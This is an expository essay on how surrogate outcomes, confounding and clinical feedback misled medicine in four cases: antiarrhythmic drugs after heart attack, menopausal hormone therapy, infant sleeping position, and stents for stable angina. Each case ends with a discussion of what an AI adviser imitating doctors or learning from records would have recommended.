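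Encainide and flecainide block sodium channels, the openings that let current into heart cells and so spread each beat. This makes the muscle harder to excite, so fewer extra beats start, but it also slows the electrical signal. In a heart that is scarred or short of oxygen, a slow signal can travel around the damaged area, return to muscle that is ready to fire again, and keep circulating as a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm. The investigators wrote in 1991 that the mechanism of the extra deaths remained unknown, but later accounts, such as *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025), attribute them to scars and poor blood supply. The drugs also weaken the heart's contraction, which may be why 11 treated patients died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo.

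The trial showed that these drugs increase deaths among such patients, but it couldn't show whether the extra beats themselves are harmless. It measured only the drugs' net effect, and suppressing the beats might prevent some deaths while the drugs' other effects cause more.

The surrogate was a poor guide for choosing between drugs. Hampton's team lost interest in beta blockers, which reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart, because they hardly affected arrhythmias after a heart attack. Teo, Yusuf and Furberg (1993) later combined 138 randomized trials with 98,000 patients in *Effects of Prophylactic Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Acute Myocardial Infarction*. Beta blockers cut the odds of death by 19%. Class I drugs, the group that includes encainide, flecainide and older drugs such as quinidine, raised the odds by 14%. Amiodarone, which also suppresses extra beats but works differently,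 appeared to cut the odds by 29%, though from only eight trials. So a rule of always suppressing the extra beats would have been unreliable, and so would a rule of never doing so.

### How many people died

The journalist Thomas Moore claimed in his book *Deadly Medicine* that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more than 50,000 people in two years while the trial was enrolling patients. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States at the peak. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, checked such claims against national statistics. Coronary deaths fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, while sales of flecainide and encainide rose and fell. Anderson and colleagues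 calculated that even 6,000 additional deaths a year would have shown up in the statistics.

That is good evidence against the new drugs having caused many additional deaths, but weaker evidence about the whole class. Total sales of class I drugs did not grow when the new ones arrived, so the new drugs mostly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were causing deaths at a similar rate, those deaths would already have been part of the trend. The true number of deaths is unknown. Applying the trial's excess death rate to all 200,000 users gives roughly 10,000 deaths in ten months, but many of those people were taking the drugs for other rhythm disorders, in which the risk may have been lower.

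### The warnings before 1989

Cardiologists knew that these drugs could make arrhythmias worse. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985) surveyed specialists at American university hospitals, and 98% of the 65 who answered had seen it happen to their own patients. *Drug conversion of nonsustained ventricular tachycardia* (1982) described 83 patients with a history of rapid ventricular rhythms, whose doctors tried to provoke an arrhythmia with electrical pacing before and during drug treatment. In 11 of them, a drug turned short runs of rapid beats into sustained ones, and encainide did so in seven of the 11. Their natural arrhythmias had looked well controlled beforehand, so the surrogate had improved while the danger increased.

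These reports did not settle the matter, because they came from patients with more serious arrhythmias. Doctors found the problem 2.5 times as common in people who had already had a sustained dangerous rhythm, and the trial excluded most such people. A careful reader would have concluded, as the trial's designers did, that its patients were at fairly low risk. Pratt and Moye add that the manufacturers' records on the two drugs covered more than 3,000 patients and gave no sign of harm on this scale. The extra deaths also occurred throughout the ten months, which did not fit the usual idea of how such drugs worsen rhythm.

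Ruskin and colleagues (1983) reported that 30% to 60% of people resuscitated from cardiac arrest outside a hospital had been taking antiarrhythmic drugs. That is alarming, but confounding could explain it, because doctors gave the drugs to people they expected to have a cardiac arrest.

The most direct warning came from a small randomized trial that Hampton's team completed in 1980. Lorcainide, a close relative of flecainide, reduced serious arrhythmias in people who had just had a heart attack. Nine of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. By a standard exact test, chance alone would produce a split this uneven in about one trial out of 65. But the researchers had designed the trial to measure arrhythmias, had seen other small trials give misleading results, and found no pattern in the causes of death, so they attributed the difference in deaths to chance.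 Several journals rejected the paper, and it did not appear until 1993.

Meanwhile, reviewers had begun to pool the published trials. According to *Testing Treatments*, a 1983 review found no evidence that antiarrhythmic drugs reduced deaths. A 1988 review combined 14 trials of lidocaine and found that the odds of early death were about a third higher with the drug, although the uncertainty ranged from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase. A third review, in 1989, found a statistically significant increase in deaths in hospital trials. Chalmers (2015) argues in *The true lorcainide story* that attention to these reviews would have prevented many deaths. The reviews were a reason for doubt, but the 1988 review concerned injections in the first hours or days after a heart attack. Applying it to different drugs taken for months also required an assumption about mechanism.

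### What an AI would have advised in 1988

Before the trial's results came out, 252 American cardiologists answered a survey about their practice. About half gave rhythm drugs to patients like those in the trial, and 80 to 100% did when a patient had both heart disease and symptoms. A model that imitated them would have recommended a drug to about half of the patients without symptoms and nearly all of those with symptoms. Often it would have picked a beta blocker, the most common first choice, which would have done some good. In other cases it would have picked a class I drug, mentioned that the drug can occasionally make the rhythm worse, and ordered another monitor recording to check. The recording would have shown fewer extra beats, so the model would have continued the treatment.

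Always taking the majority's answer can remove independent errors, but it would have helped little where the profession was evenly split. The model's advice would have depended on which half happened to be slightly larger in its training data.

An AI that reasoned better from the same literature could have noticed that no trial had shown that suppressing the beats saves lives, and that encainide could make a patient's heart more dangerous while the monitor looked fine. It could also have noticed that the beta blocker timolol had reduced deaths in a Norwegian trial in 1981, even though drugs of its kind barely affected the beats. Some doctors had already reached most of these conclusions. A group that followed 123 patients on rhythm drugs found major adverse reactions in 29% of them and advised against treating people at low risk. An AI that graded the evidence for each recommendation would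 have rated this one poorly. It would probably have advised a beta blocker and no class I drug, which would have saved lives.

But it could not have known that the drugs more than doubled the death rate, or even that they did more harm than good. Suppose that 5 in 100 such patients would die suddenly within a year, and that the drug itself kills 1 in 100. If suppressing the beats prevents half of the sudden deaths, the drug saves a net 1.5 lives per hundred patients. If it prevents none, the drug causes one extra death per hundred. The textbooks of 1988 gave no reliable figure for either effect, and a reasoner who accepted the usual view that the drugs seldom harmed this kind of patient could have recommended them without making a logical mistake. The trial found nearly five extra deaths per hundred patients in ten months, a worse result than in either example.

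The best evidence against the drugs before 1989 was also controlled outcome feedback rather than physiology. It came from deaths that other people had recorded in randomized trials. An AI could have combined those results sooner than the profession did, but it could not have read the lorcainide trial, which was unpublished.

An AI that refused every treatment without such evidence would also withhold some treatments that work. The first trial of a beta blocker after a heart attack appeared in 1965, but the evidence remained unconvincing until the early 1980s, so the AI would have withheld a useful drug for all that time.

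Practice changed unevenly after the trial. Anderson, Pratt and their co-authors report that sales of flecainide and similar drugs fell by 75%. But AHRQ's *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s* reports that Americans still filled 5.5 million prescriptions for class I drugs in 1995, and 2.4 million in 2000. Most prescriptions for antiarrhythmic drugs were for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers, though some may have gone to people with coronary disease. Guidelines also extended the warning about flecainide to related drugs and to other kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that this went beyond the evidence. Later trials mostly excluded such patients, so there is no good evidence on whether cardiologists' caution is right, and a model that imitates them will copy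 it.

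## Hormone therapy and infant sleeping position, two tests of learning from records

A randomized trial showed that the heart-rhythm drugs were harmful, but most practices never get such a trial. Hospitals, insurers and researchers keep records of which treatments people received and how they fared, and an AI could learn from millions of these histories without experimenting on anyone. Two cases show that this method can give wrong answers as well as right ones. Studies of women who took hormones after menopause suggested that the hormones prevented heart disease, but a trial later found that they did not. Studies of infant deaths correctly suggested that putting babies to sleep face down was dangerous, but hardly anyone acted on them for about twenty years.

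### Hormones as protection for the heart

After menopause the ovaries make much less estrogen, and many women have hot flashes, night sweats and poor sleep. Hormone therapy replaces some of the estrogen, which relieves these symptoms and prevents bone loss. Women who still have a uterus usually take a second hormone, a progestin, because estrogen alone can cause cancer of the uterine lining. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, American prescriptions for hormone therapy rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because of a newer idea that hormones also protected the heart.

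This idea had better support than the theory about extra heartbeats. Cohort studies, which observe large groups over time, suggested that women on hormones had 40% to 50% less heart disease. When researchers pooled such studies in 1998, users of estrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the risk of non-users. Hormones also improved cholesterol levels, and animal experiments gave encouraging results. An AI that imitated doctors in the mid-1990s would probably have told many healthy women that hormones were good for their hearts. An AI that learned from the recorded results of treatment would have said the same more confidently.

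### The Women's Health Initiative trial

The Women's Health Initiative was a large American research program on the health of older women. Between 1993 and 1998, its 40 clinics recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a uterus. Researchers randomly assigned 8,506 of them to a daily pill of estrogen and progestin, the most widely used combination in the country, and 8,102 to a placebo. They mainly wanted to know whether the pill prevented heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease.

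The investigators planned to follow the women for about eight and a half years. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the trial's safety board recommended stopping, because breast cancers had passed a limit set in advance and the harms as a whole outweighed the benefits. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) reports these rates:

| Events per 10,000 women per year | Hormones | Placebo | Hazard ratio |
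|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | 1.29 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | 1.41 |
| Blood clots in the veins or lungs | 34 | 16 | 2.11 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | 1.26 |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 | 0.63 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | 0.66 |
| Death from any cause | 52 | 53 | 0.98 |

The hazard ratio is roughly the rate on hormones divided by the rate on placebo. The added risks were small for any one woman, but doctors were prescribing the pill to healthy women to prevent disease, and overall it caused slightly more than it prevented.

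The trial gives only moderate evidence that the pill causes heart disease, but strong evidence that it doesn't reduce the risk by 40% to 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio was 1.02 to 1.63, or 0.85 to 1.97 after the investigators adjusted for checking the data repeatedly. A 40% to 50% reduction would be a ratio of 0.5 to 0.6, which is below both intervals. A surrogate outcome had again misled doctors, since the pill lowered "bad" cholesterol by 12.7% and raised "good" cholesterol by 7.3% relative to placebo.

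### How confounding can create a benefit

A made-up example shows how a pill that has no effect on heart attacks can seem to prevent nearly half of them. In a group of 20,000 women, half look after their health carefully. Over some period, 1% of the careful women and 3% of the others have a heart attack, and hormones make no difference to either group. But 80% of the careful women take hormones, and only 20% of the others do.

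| | Take hormones | Heart attacks | Do not take them | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful women | 8,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Other women | 2,000 | 60 | 8,000 | 240 |
| All | 10,000 | 140 (1.4%) | 10,000 | 260 (2.6%) |

The women on hormones have 46% fewer heart attacks, because most of them are careful women.

If the records show who is careful, an analyst can correct this by comparing careful women with careful women and the rest with the rest, and then averaging the two comparisons. The adjustment formula expresses this as

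E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ E[Y | T = t, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over all values of z. Y is the outcome, T is the treatment, and Z stands for the characteristics that influence both. The left side is the average outcome if everybody received treatment t. On the right, E[Y | T = t, Z = z] is the average outcome in the records among people of kind z who received it, and P(Z = z) is the share of such people in the whole population. In the example, the formula gives ½ · 1% + ½ · 3% = 2% with hormones and the same 2% without them, so the benefit disappears.

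The formula requires some people of every kind to have received each treatment, since otherwise the records contain nothing to average. It also requires Z to include every confounder. Weisenthal stresses that nobody can verify this second assumption from the data. In his hypothetical example, an analyst studying statins would get a wrong estimate because the records omit patients' socioeconomic status.

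Without the information about carefulness, the records in the example show only that 10,000 women on hormones had 140 heart attacks and 10,000 others had 260. A second population, in which all the women are equally careful and hormones prevent 46% of heart attacks, would have identical records. No method of analysis can tell the two populations apart from these records, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more precise. An analyst can look for signs that the groups differ, such as fewer car accidents among women on hormones, which hormones could hardly prevent. But finding no such sign does not prove that the groups are alike.

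In practice, analysts adjust for whatever was recorded. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* used Women's Health Initiative data for another question, and adjusted its results on heart attacks for age, weight, blood pressure, smoking, drinking, education, income and past illness, among other things. The list is thorough but omits how closely a woman follows medical advice, a gap that would not matter in a randomized trial.

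### Reanalyzing the cohort studies

The best-known explanation for the gap between the cohort studies and the trial is that women who chose hormones were healthier to begin with, but there are at least two others. One is that the effect on the heart may depend on age. Women usually start hormones around menopause, when their symptoms are worst, while the average woman in the trial was 63. If age does matter, both kinds of study could be right about the women they followed.

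The remaining explanation is that a cohort study comparing women already taking hormones with women who aren't will miss many early heart attacks, because some of the women died or stopped treatment before the comparison began. In the trial's first year, 43 women on hormones developed coronary disease, compared with 23 on placebo. Based on the trial's yearly counts, the rate on hormones was 1.26 times the rate on placebo over the whole trial, and 1.14 times without the first year. So missing the early cases could explain some of the gap, but it could not by itself make hormones look protective.

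Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, a cohort whose earlier results had suggested that hormone therapy was protective. They used trial emulation, in which researchers write down the rules of the trial they would like to run and then select the people, treatments and starting dates that fit from existing records. They treated the nurses' histories as a series of small trials, each comparing eligible women who had just started estrogen and progestin with eligible women who had not. They kept each woman in her original group even if she later started or stopped treatment, as real trials do.

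| Women in the Nurses' Health Study | Hazard ratio for coronary disease | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 | 0.92–2.20 |
| Entire follow-up | 0.96 | 0.78–1.18 |
| Started within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 | 0.61–1.14 |
| Started later | 1.12 | 0.84–1.48 |

The large protective effect disappeared. The trial's counts for its first two years also give a ratio of 1.42, although with intervals this wide the exact match is partly luck. Hernán and colleagues conclude that time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. If so, a better analysis of the nurses' records could have found a roughly correct answer before 2002.

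One reason for caution is that Hernán and colleagues already knew the trial's result, whereas an analyst in 1995 would have had no such result to check a method against. Another is that observational studies and trials continued to disagree in later research. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, which covered studies published from 2000 to 2019, still found 21% fewer heart attacks among hormone users in the observational studies, but 14% more strokes in the trials. Both kinds of study showed more blood clots. Some of the disagreement may be because the women in the trials were older and sicker, and some because the hormone users in the observational studies were healthier to begin with.

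### Younger women and the American warning label

The timing hypothesis is that hormones help healthy arteries near menopause but harm older, diseased ones. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reviews the case for it. In both of the program's hormone trials, women closer to menopause tended to do better on hormones than women further from it. Scans of women in their fifties showed less calcium in the coronary arteries of those taking estrogen alone. But KEEPS, a separate trial that gave newly menopausal women hormones or a placebo for four years, found no significant difference in scans of coronary calcium or neck artery thickness. All these scans measured surrogate outcomes. The 2002 report also found no noteworthy difference by age in the pill's effect on the heart.

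The type of hormone may also matter. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that the program's trial of estrogen alone, which ran until 2004, found no significant increase in coronary disease. A Swedish emulation based on national registers, *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, found no clear change in risk with most current preparations, but a 52% increase with tibolone. On this evidence, taking hormones for hot flashes soon after menopause probably adds little or nothing to a woman's risk of heart disease, though the evidence that it protects her heart is much weaker.

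After the 2002 trial, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, on hormone products. Many doctors became cautious about prescribing them, as RAPS's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies* recounts. On November 10, 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (2025) announced that the FDA would start removing the warnings, and blamed two decades of "fear and misinformation". Bloomberg Government's *FDA Pulls Warning Labels From Hormone Replacement Therapies* (2025) quotes FDA commissioner Marty Makary saying that tens of millions of women had missed "life-changing and long-term health benefits". A panel he convened that July had dismissed the 2002 study and urged the change.

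Supporters included the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which warned that women who have had breast cancer should still not take hormones that act on the whole body, according to Consultant360. *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025) reports that some doctors considered the process flawed. When the FDA relabeled three more estrogen patches in October 2026, Reiss (2026) wrote on the Israeli news site ynet that it had done so without an advisory committee or any presentation of evidence.

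The new labels change less than either side's language implies. Statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia are no longer in the boxed warning, but EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports that the patches' labels still warn of heart disease and breast cancer elsewhere. The approved use is still the relief of symptoms, and *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (Ungar, 2026) describes a growing consensus that doctors should treat these symptoms rather than leave women to endure them. A model that imitated the cautious doctors of 2010 would therefore have withheld an effective treatment from some women who could have taken it at little risk, which is a different mistake from the one a model imitating the doctors of 1995 would have made.

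### Laying babies on their fronts

Sudden infant death syndrome is the sudden death of an apparently healthy baby for which investigators find no cause. In 1944 Harold Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noted that two-thirds of babies thought to have suffocated had died face down, although most babies at the time slept in other positions. Health officials campaigned against front sleeping. In 1945 a pediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet. He rejected the suffocation theory, and also objected that it made parents feel guilty. The campaign soon ended.

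Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, traced advice on sleeping position through 83 books and pamphlets on baby care available in Britain. Until the mid-1950s nearly all of them favored the back or side, but then many switched to the front. Benjamin Spock, whose *Baby and Child Care* was one of the best-known guides for parents, recommended the back in his 1955 edition and the front in 1956. He later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might develop a flattened head. Other writers copied these arguments or claimed that front sleeping relieved gas. A few objected, including one in 1966 who called front sleeping an "American fashion", but books went on recommending it until 1988.

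As with the heart drugs, the advice rested on a plausible mechanism that nobody had tested. Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that babies on their backs inhale more vomit, cry more or have more colic. But parents can see that babies sleep longer on their fronts, probably because they wake less easily, which may also be part of the danger. An adviser that learned from parents' approval the next morning could have learned to recommend the front, because nearly all the babies were fine and well rested. A model imitating the experts would have suggested the front or the side, and seldom the back, the safest position, because few books recommended the back between the mid-1950s and 1990.

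### What two studies had shown by 1970

Researchers could not ethically assign babies to a position they suspected of killing them, and *Sleep position and sleep apnea in newborns* still gives safety as the reason for relying on observational data. The evidence came mainly from case-control studies, which compared babies who died with similar babies who didn't. A study of London deaths, published in 1965, found that 25% of 107 babies who died had been on their fronts, compared with 11% of 183 living babies. In a Northern Ireland study published in 1970, the figures were 7% of 139 babies who died and 4% of 143 living babies.

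Gilbert and colleagues searched the literature up to 2002, found 40 usable studies, and pooled them in order of publication, recalculating the odds ratio after adding each one. For a rare event, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. After the first two studies, the odds ratio for front sleeping compared with back sleeping was already 2.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.47. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone was an unlikely explanation.

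Nobody combined the two studies at the time. The second researcher doubted his own finding because it was statistically significant for babies' usual sleeping position but not for the position in which parents found them dead. An American researcher reported that 85% of the babies in a large study had died face down and said this was normal for the community, but gave no figures for living babies. Researchers also compared front sleeping with back and side sleeping combined, which hid part of the danger because side sleeping is somewhat risky too. On that comparison, the pooled evidence did not become statistically significant until 1986. No new comparative study of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986, though several teams were collecting data, and the first overview came in 1988.

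It is debatable whether the 1970 evidence would have justified new advice. A skeptic could point out that the London study had compared the position in which a coroner found each dead baby with the position in which health visitors said living babies usually slept. Researchers were also examining many other possible causes, some of which would have looked significant by chance. Gilbert and colleagues avoided that problem in 2005 because they knew which cause to look for. But turning a baby over is free, and no data supported the arguments for putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even if two studies were too few to change the advice, a review should have prompted others to publish sooner.

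As with the early trials of heart-rhythm drugs, an AI could have combined these published results sooner than the profession did, without feedback on its own advice.

### The fall in deaths

In the late 1980s larger studies from several countries confirmed the danger of front sleeping, and Britain launched its national "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. Sudden infant deaths fell by 50% to 70% in many countries as front sleeping declined. Gilbert and colleagues consider this fall the strongest evidence that front sleeping kills. A fall after a campaign is normally weak evidence, because other things change at the same time, but this one was fast and large and occurred in many places.

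They also estimated how many babies had died because of the old advice. They assumed that, without it, the death rate in England and Wales after the first month of life would have been 0.6 per 1,000 births from 1974 on, as it was in the year after the campaign. At that rate, about 11,000 fewer babies would have died up to 1991, or nearly 12 a week. For the United States, the rest of Europe, Australia and New Zealand, they put the number at 50,000 or more. They call the British calculation crude. It attributes the whole difference to the advice, and an earlier warning would have saved fewer babies than this if parents had been slow to follow it.

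The problem has not disappeared. Ding, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants*, report about 3,500 sleep-related infant deaths a year in the United States from all causes, including accidental suffocation. About a fifth of mothers lay their babies to sleep in a position other than on their backs within six months of birth.

### How good advice-takers distort the records

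The infant studies had the same kind of confounding as the hormone studies. Families who follow health advice tend to be at lower risk for other reasons, such as income. When experts recommended front sleeping, these families followed the advice, and their babies' low risk made the position look safer than it was. After the advice changed, families like these switched to the back, which left front sleeping more common among families already at high risk. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. Their pooled odds ratio for front compared with back was 2.95 in studies from before the change and 6.91 in later ones. The true figure may lie between the two. Biased reporting by grieving parents could also have contributed to the difference.

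*Sudden infant death syndrome prevention* cites studies that adjusted for other differences between families and still found odds ratios from 2.3 to 13.1 for front sleeping. The danger was large enough to detect despite the bias. If front sleeping had raised the risk by only a third, as the hormone pill seems to have done for heart disease, the healthy adopter effect could have hidden the danger or even made front sleeping look protective.

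This is a particular problem for an AI that learns from the results of accepted advice. People who follow the advice are likely to be healthier anyway, so the advice seems to work, and the AI recommends it more strongly. Learning from records is safest when the effect is very large or when people receive different treatments for reasons unrelated to their health.

### How often emulated trials match real ones

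Researchers have tested trial emulation by repeating real trials with records and comparing the results. The best-known project, RCT-DUPLICATE, emulated 32 trials using three American databases of insurance claims. The correlation between the emulated and real effects was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it rose to 0.93 among the 16 trials that the records allowed the team to copy closely. The conditions were favorable because, as *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* explains, the team chose trials whose treatments, patients and main outcomes could be identified in claims data.

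*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collects 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies.

| | All 106 pairs | 62 close emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of effects | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 79% | 87% |
| Emulated effect within the trial's 95% interval | 69% | 79% |
| Same verdict on statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

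Emulations were not biased in one direction overall, but agreement was worse when a treatment took a long time to work. Emulation appears to be harder for cancer trials. *Target trial emulation in oncology* found that 9 of 21 emulations satisfied both the third and fourth tests in the table.

The 79% is easy to misread. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the formula behind it:

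Z = (trial effect − emulated effect) / √(trial variance + emulation variance)

The two studies agree if Z lies between −1.96 and 1.96. The effects here are logarithms of the hazard ratios, and the variances measure their uncertainty. Less precise studies make the denominator larger, so they agree more easily. For hormones, comparing the pooled cohort estimate of 0.66 with the trial's 1.29 gives a Z of about 4, which clearly fails. The emulated figure of 0.96 for the nurses' entire follow-up gives about 1.9 and passes. Yet the trial suggests harm and the emulation suggests no effect, so a doctor might well give different advice depending on which she had read.

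All the emulations that Wang and colleagues reviewed also came after the original trials, so researchers who knew the results could have adjusted their methods to match or left failures unpublished. An AI giving advice on an untested practice would have no trial result to guide it. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 observational studies that appeared before the corresponding trials. Those studies, which were ordinary analyses of routine records and not emulations, markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment.

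Nearly all of the 106 pairs concerned drugs. Wang and colleagues left out behavioral and educational programs because these are hard to standardize and measure, so their figures don't measure how well records would guide an AI that advises teachers or therapists.

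## Stents for stable angina and what clinicians see in their own patients

Doctors had little chance of noticing the deaths that heart-rhythm drugs caused, but cardiologists who put stents into narrowed heart arteries get constant feedback. An X-ray shows within minutes whether the artery is open, and many patients report less chest pain at the next visit. Those results seemed to support stenting, but randomized trials later found that it doesn't prevent heart attacks or deaths in most patients with stable disease.

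### The case for opening a narrowed artery

Angina is chest pain that occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood, a shortage called ischemia. The usual cause is plaque, a fatty deposit that narrows a coronary artery. In stable angina, the pain follows a steady pattern, often coming on with effort, and patients can live with it for years. In percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), a cardiologist threads a thin tube through an artery in the wrist or groin to the heart, inflates a balloon to widen the narrowed section, and usually leaves behind a stent, a small mesh tube that holds the artery open.

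PCI lowers the risk of death for people having a heart attack, when a clot has blocked an artery. A narrowing looks like an earlier stage of the same problem, so it was natural to expect that opening it would prevent a heart attack. *Optimal Medical Therapy with or without PCI for Stable Coronary Disease* (Boden, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2007) reports that by 2004 American doctors were performing more than a million stent procedures a year, and that about 85% of all PCI was elective treatment of stable disease. Hospital records supported the practice too. *Initial Invasive or Conservative Strategy for Stable Coronary Disease* (Maron, Hochman and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of 10,627 patients at a single center. Among those with ischemia in at least 10% of the heart muscle, patients whose doctors soon restored the blood supply were less likely to die of heart disease than patients who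 had no procedure.

Treatment guidelines were more cautious and advised starting with drugs, exercise and diet. The trials then available had shown only that PCI reduced angina and improved exercise performance in the short term, and they covered fewer than 3,000 patients. A model trained on cardiologists' decisions would therefore probably have recommended stents more readily than one trained on their guidelines.

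### Trials that counted deaths and heart attacks

Boden and colleagues' COURAGE trial enrolled 2,287 patients at 50 American and Canadian centers between 1999 and 2004. All had a severe narrowing in at least one artery, and 95% had objective evidence of ischemia. The investigators randomly assigned 1,149 patients to PCI plus intensive drug treatment and 1,138 to the drug treatment alone, expecting PCI to lower the three-year rate of death or heart attack from 21% to about 16%. After a median of 4.6 years, the rate was 19.0% with PCI and 18.5% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.87 to 1.27, so PCI is unlikely to have reduced the risk by more than 13%.

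The procedures had gone very well by the standard an operator can see. Where cardiologists placed a stent, the average narrowing fell from 82% of the artery's width to 2%. But an open artery is only a surrogate outcome, and Boden and colleagues suggest why people were wrong to rely on it. The plaques that narrow an artery most cause pain and show up clearly on an X-ray, but they tend to have thick, stable caps and seldom burst. The plaques that burst and cause heart attacks often have thin caps and may hardly narrow the artery beforehand. A stent treats only the first kind, while drugs such as statins may make plaques throughout the arteries less likely to burst.

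Supporters of PCI could argue that COURAGE had tested the wrong patients. Many had only mild ischemia, and because doctors had seen X-rays of the arteries before enrollment, they may have kept the most dangerous cases out of the trial. Maron and colleagues designed ISCHEMIA to meet these objections. It enrolled 5,179 people with moderate or severe ischemia on stress tests, in 37 countries, and assigned them to an invasive or conservative strategy before doctors had seen detailed pictures of most patients' arteries. In the invasive group, 79% had PCI or bypass surgery, and about three-quarters of those patients had PCI. The conservative group started with drugs alone, and 21% had a procedure later.

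Over a median of 3.2 years, 145 patients died in the invasive group and 144 in the conservative group. The main outcome, which also included heart attacks and certain emergency hospital stays, occurred in 318 patients in the invasive group and 352 in the conservative group. The invasive group had more of these events at first, because the procedures themselves caused some heart attacks. At six months, 5.3% of the invasive group had had an event, compared with 3.4% of the conservative group. By five years the invasive group had the lower rate, 16.4% against 18.2%, though chance could explain that difference. Under a broader definition that counted more of the small heart attacks caused by procedures, the five-year rates were 21.2% in the invasive group and 19.0% in the conservative group.

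Longer follow-up has complicated the result slightly. *Survival after invasive or conservative management* reports that after seven years 12.7% of the invasive group and 13.4% of the conservative group had died, a difference that disappeared after adjustment. Cardiovascular deaths were less common in the invasive group (6.4% against 8.6%), so deaths from other causes must have been more common. It is unclear whether this pattern reflects the treatment or chance. Judith Hochman, one of the trial's leaders, told Healio (2022) that the team had funding to report final results in 2026.

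Another long follow-up, of the FAME 2 trial, appeared in January 2026. The trial tested PCI only on narrowings that measurably reduced blood flow. *Fractional flow reserve-guided percutaneous coronary intervention versus medical therapy* (2026) reports a lower combined rate of death, heart attack and urgent repeat procedures with PCI, mainly because there were fewer urgent procedures. Patients and doctors knew who already had a stent, which could affect whether a patient with chest pain goes back for a procedure.

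The trials refute the belief that PCI, added to good drug treatment, prevents deaths and heart attacks in most people with stable disease. They don't apply to someone having a heart attack. ISCHEMIA also excluded people with a serious narrowing of the left main artery, severe heart failure, or unacceptable pain despite full drug treatment. A separate trial, REVIVED-BCIS2, tested PCI in people whose hearts were badly weakened by poor blood supply. *The First and Final Answer*, a review of coronary procedures, notes that PCI did not reduce deaths or hospital stays for heart failure in that trial either.

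### Placebo procedures and relief of pain

Patients with stable angina usually have PCI to relieve their symptoms, and in COURAGE those who had it got somewhat more relief for the first few years.

| Patients free of angina | PCI and drugs | Drugs alone |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12% | 13% |
| After 1 year | 66% | 58% |
| After 3 years | 72% | 67% |
| After 5 years | 74% | 72% |

These patients knew which treatment they had received. People who have had a heart operation expect to feel better, and that expectation can change how much pain they notice and report. Researchers can measure this effect by giving the comparison group a placebo, or sham, procedure that includes everything except the treatment itself, but they seldom do. *Quality of Life Assessment in Trials of Revascularization for Chronic Stable Angina* describes the usual objection that performing a fake procedure on a volunteer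 may be unethical. It adds that critics rarely mention the opposite danger, that doctors will adopt a useless procedure and harm many more people who never volunteered.

ORBITA was the first sham-controlled trial of PCI for stable angina. *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)*, published online in November 2017, describes 200 patients, each with one severely narrowed artery, at five British hospitals. Doctors first spent six weeks adjusting the patients' medicines, after which the median patient was taking three drugs for angina, according to *Achieving Optimal Medical Therapy*. Then 105 patients had PCI and 95 had the sham procedure. Six weeks later, the PCI group could exercise 28 seconds longer than before and the sham group 12 seconds longer, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The estimated difference was 16.6 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.9 to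 42.0.

That interval includes zero, but it also includes an effect nearly as large as a drug's. Scans showed that the stents had improved the blood supply to the heart, even though the patients hardly noticed. In Imperial College London's *Study of heart stents for stable angina highlights potential of placebo effect*, first author Rasha Al-Lamee said that the link between opening an artery and relieving symptoms was less simple than everyone had hoped. The sham procedure had risks, and four patients in that group needed PCI because of complications from the wire used to measure blood pressure inside the artery.

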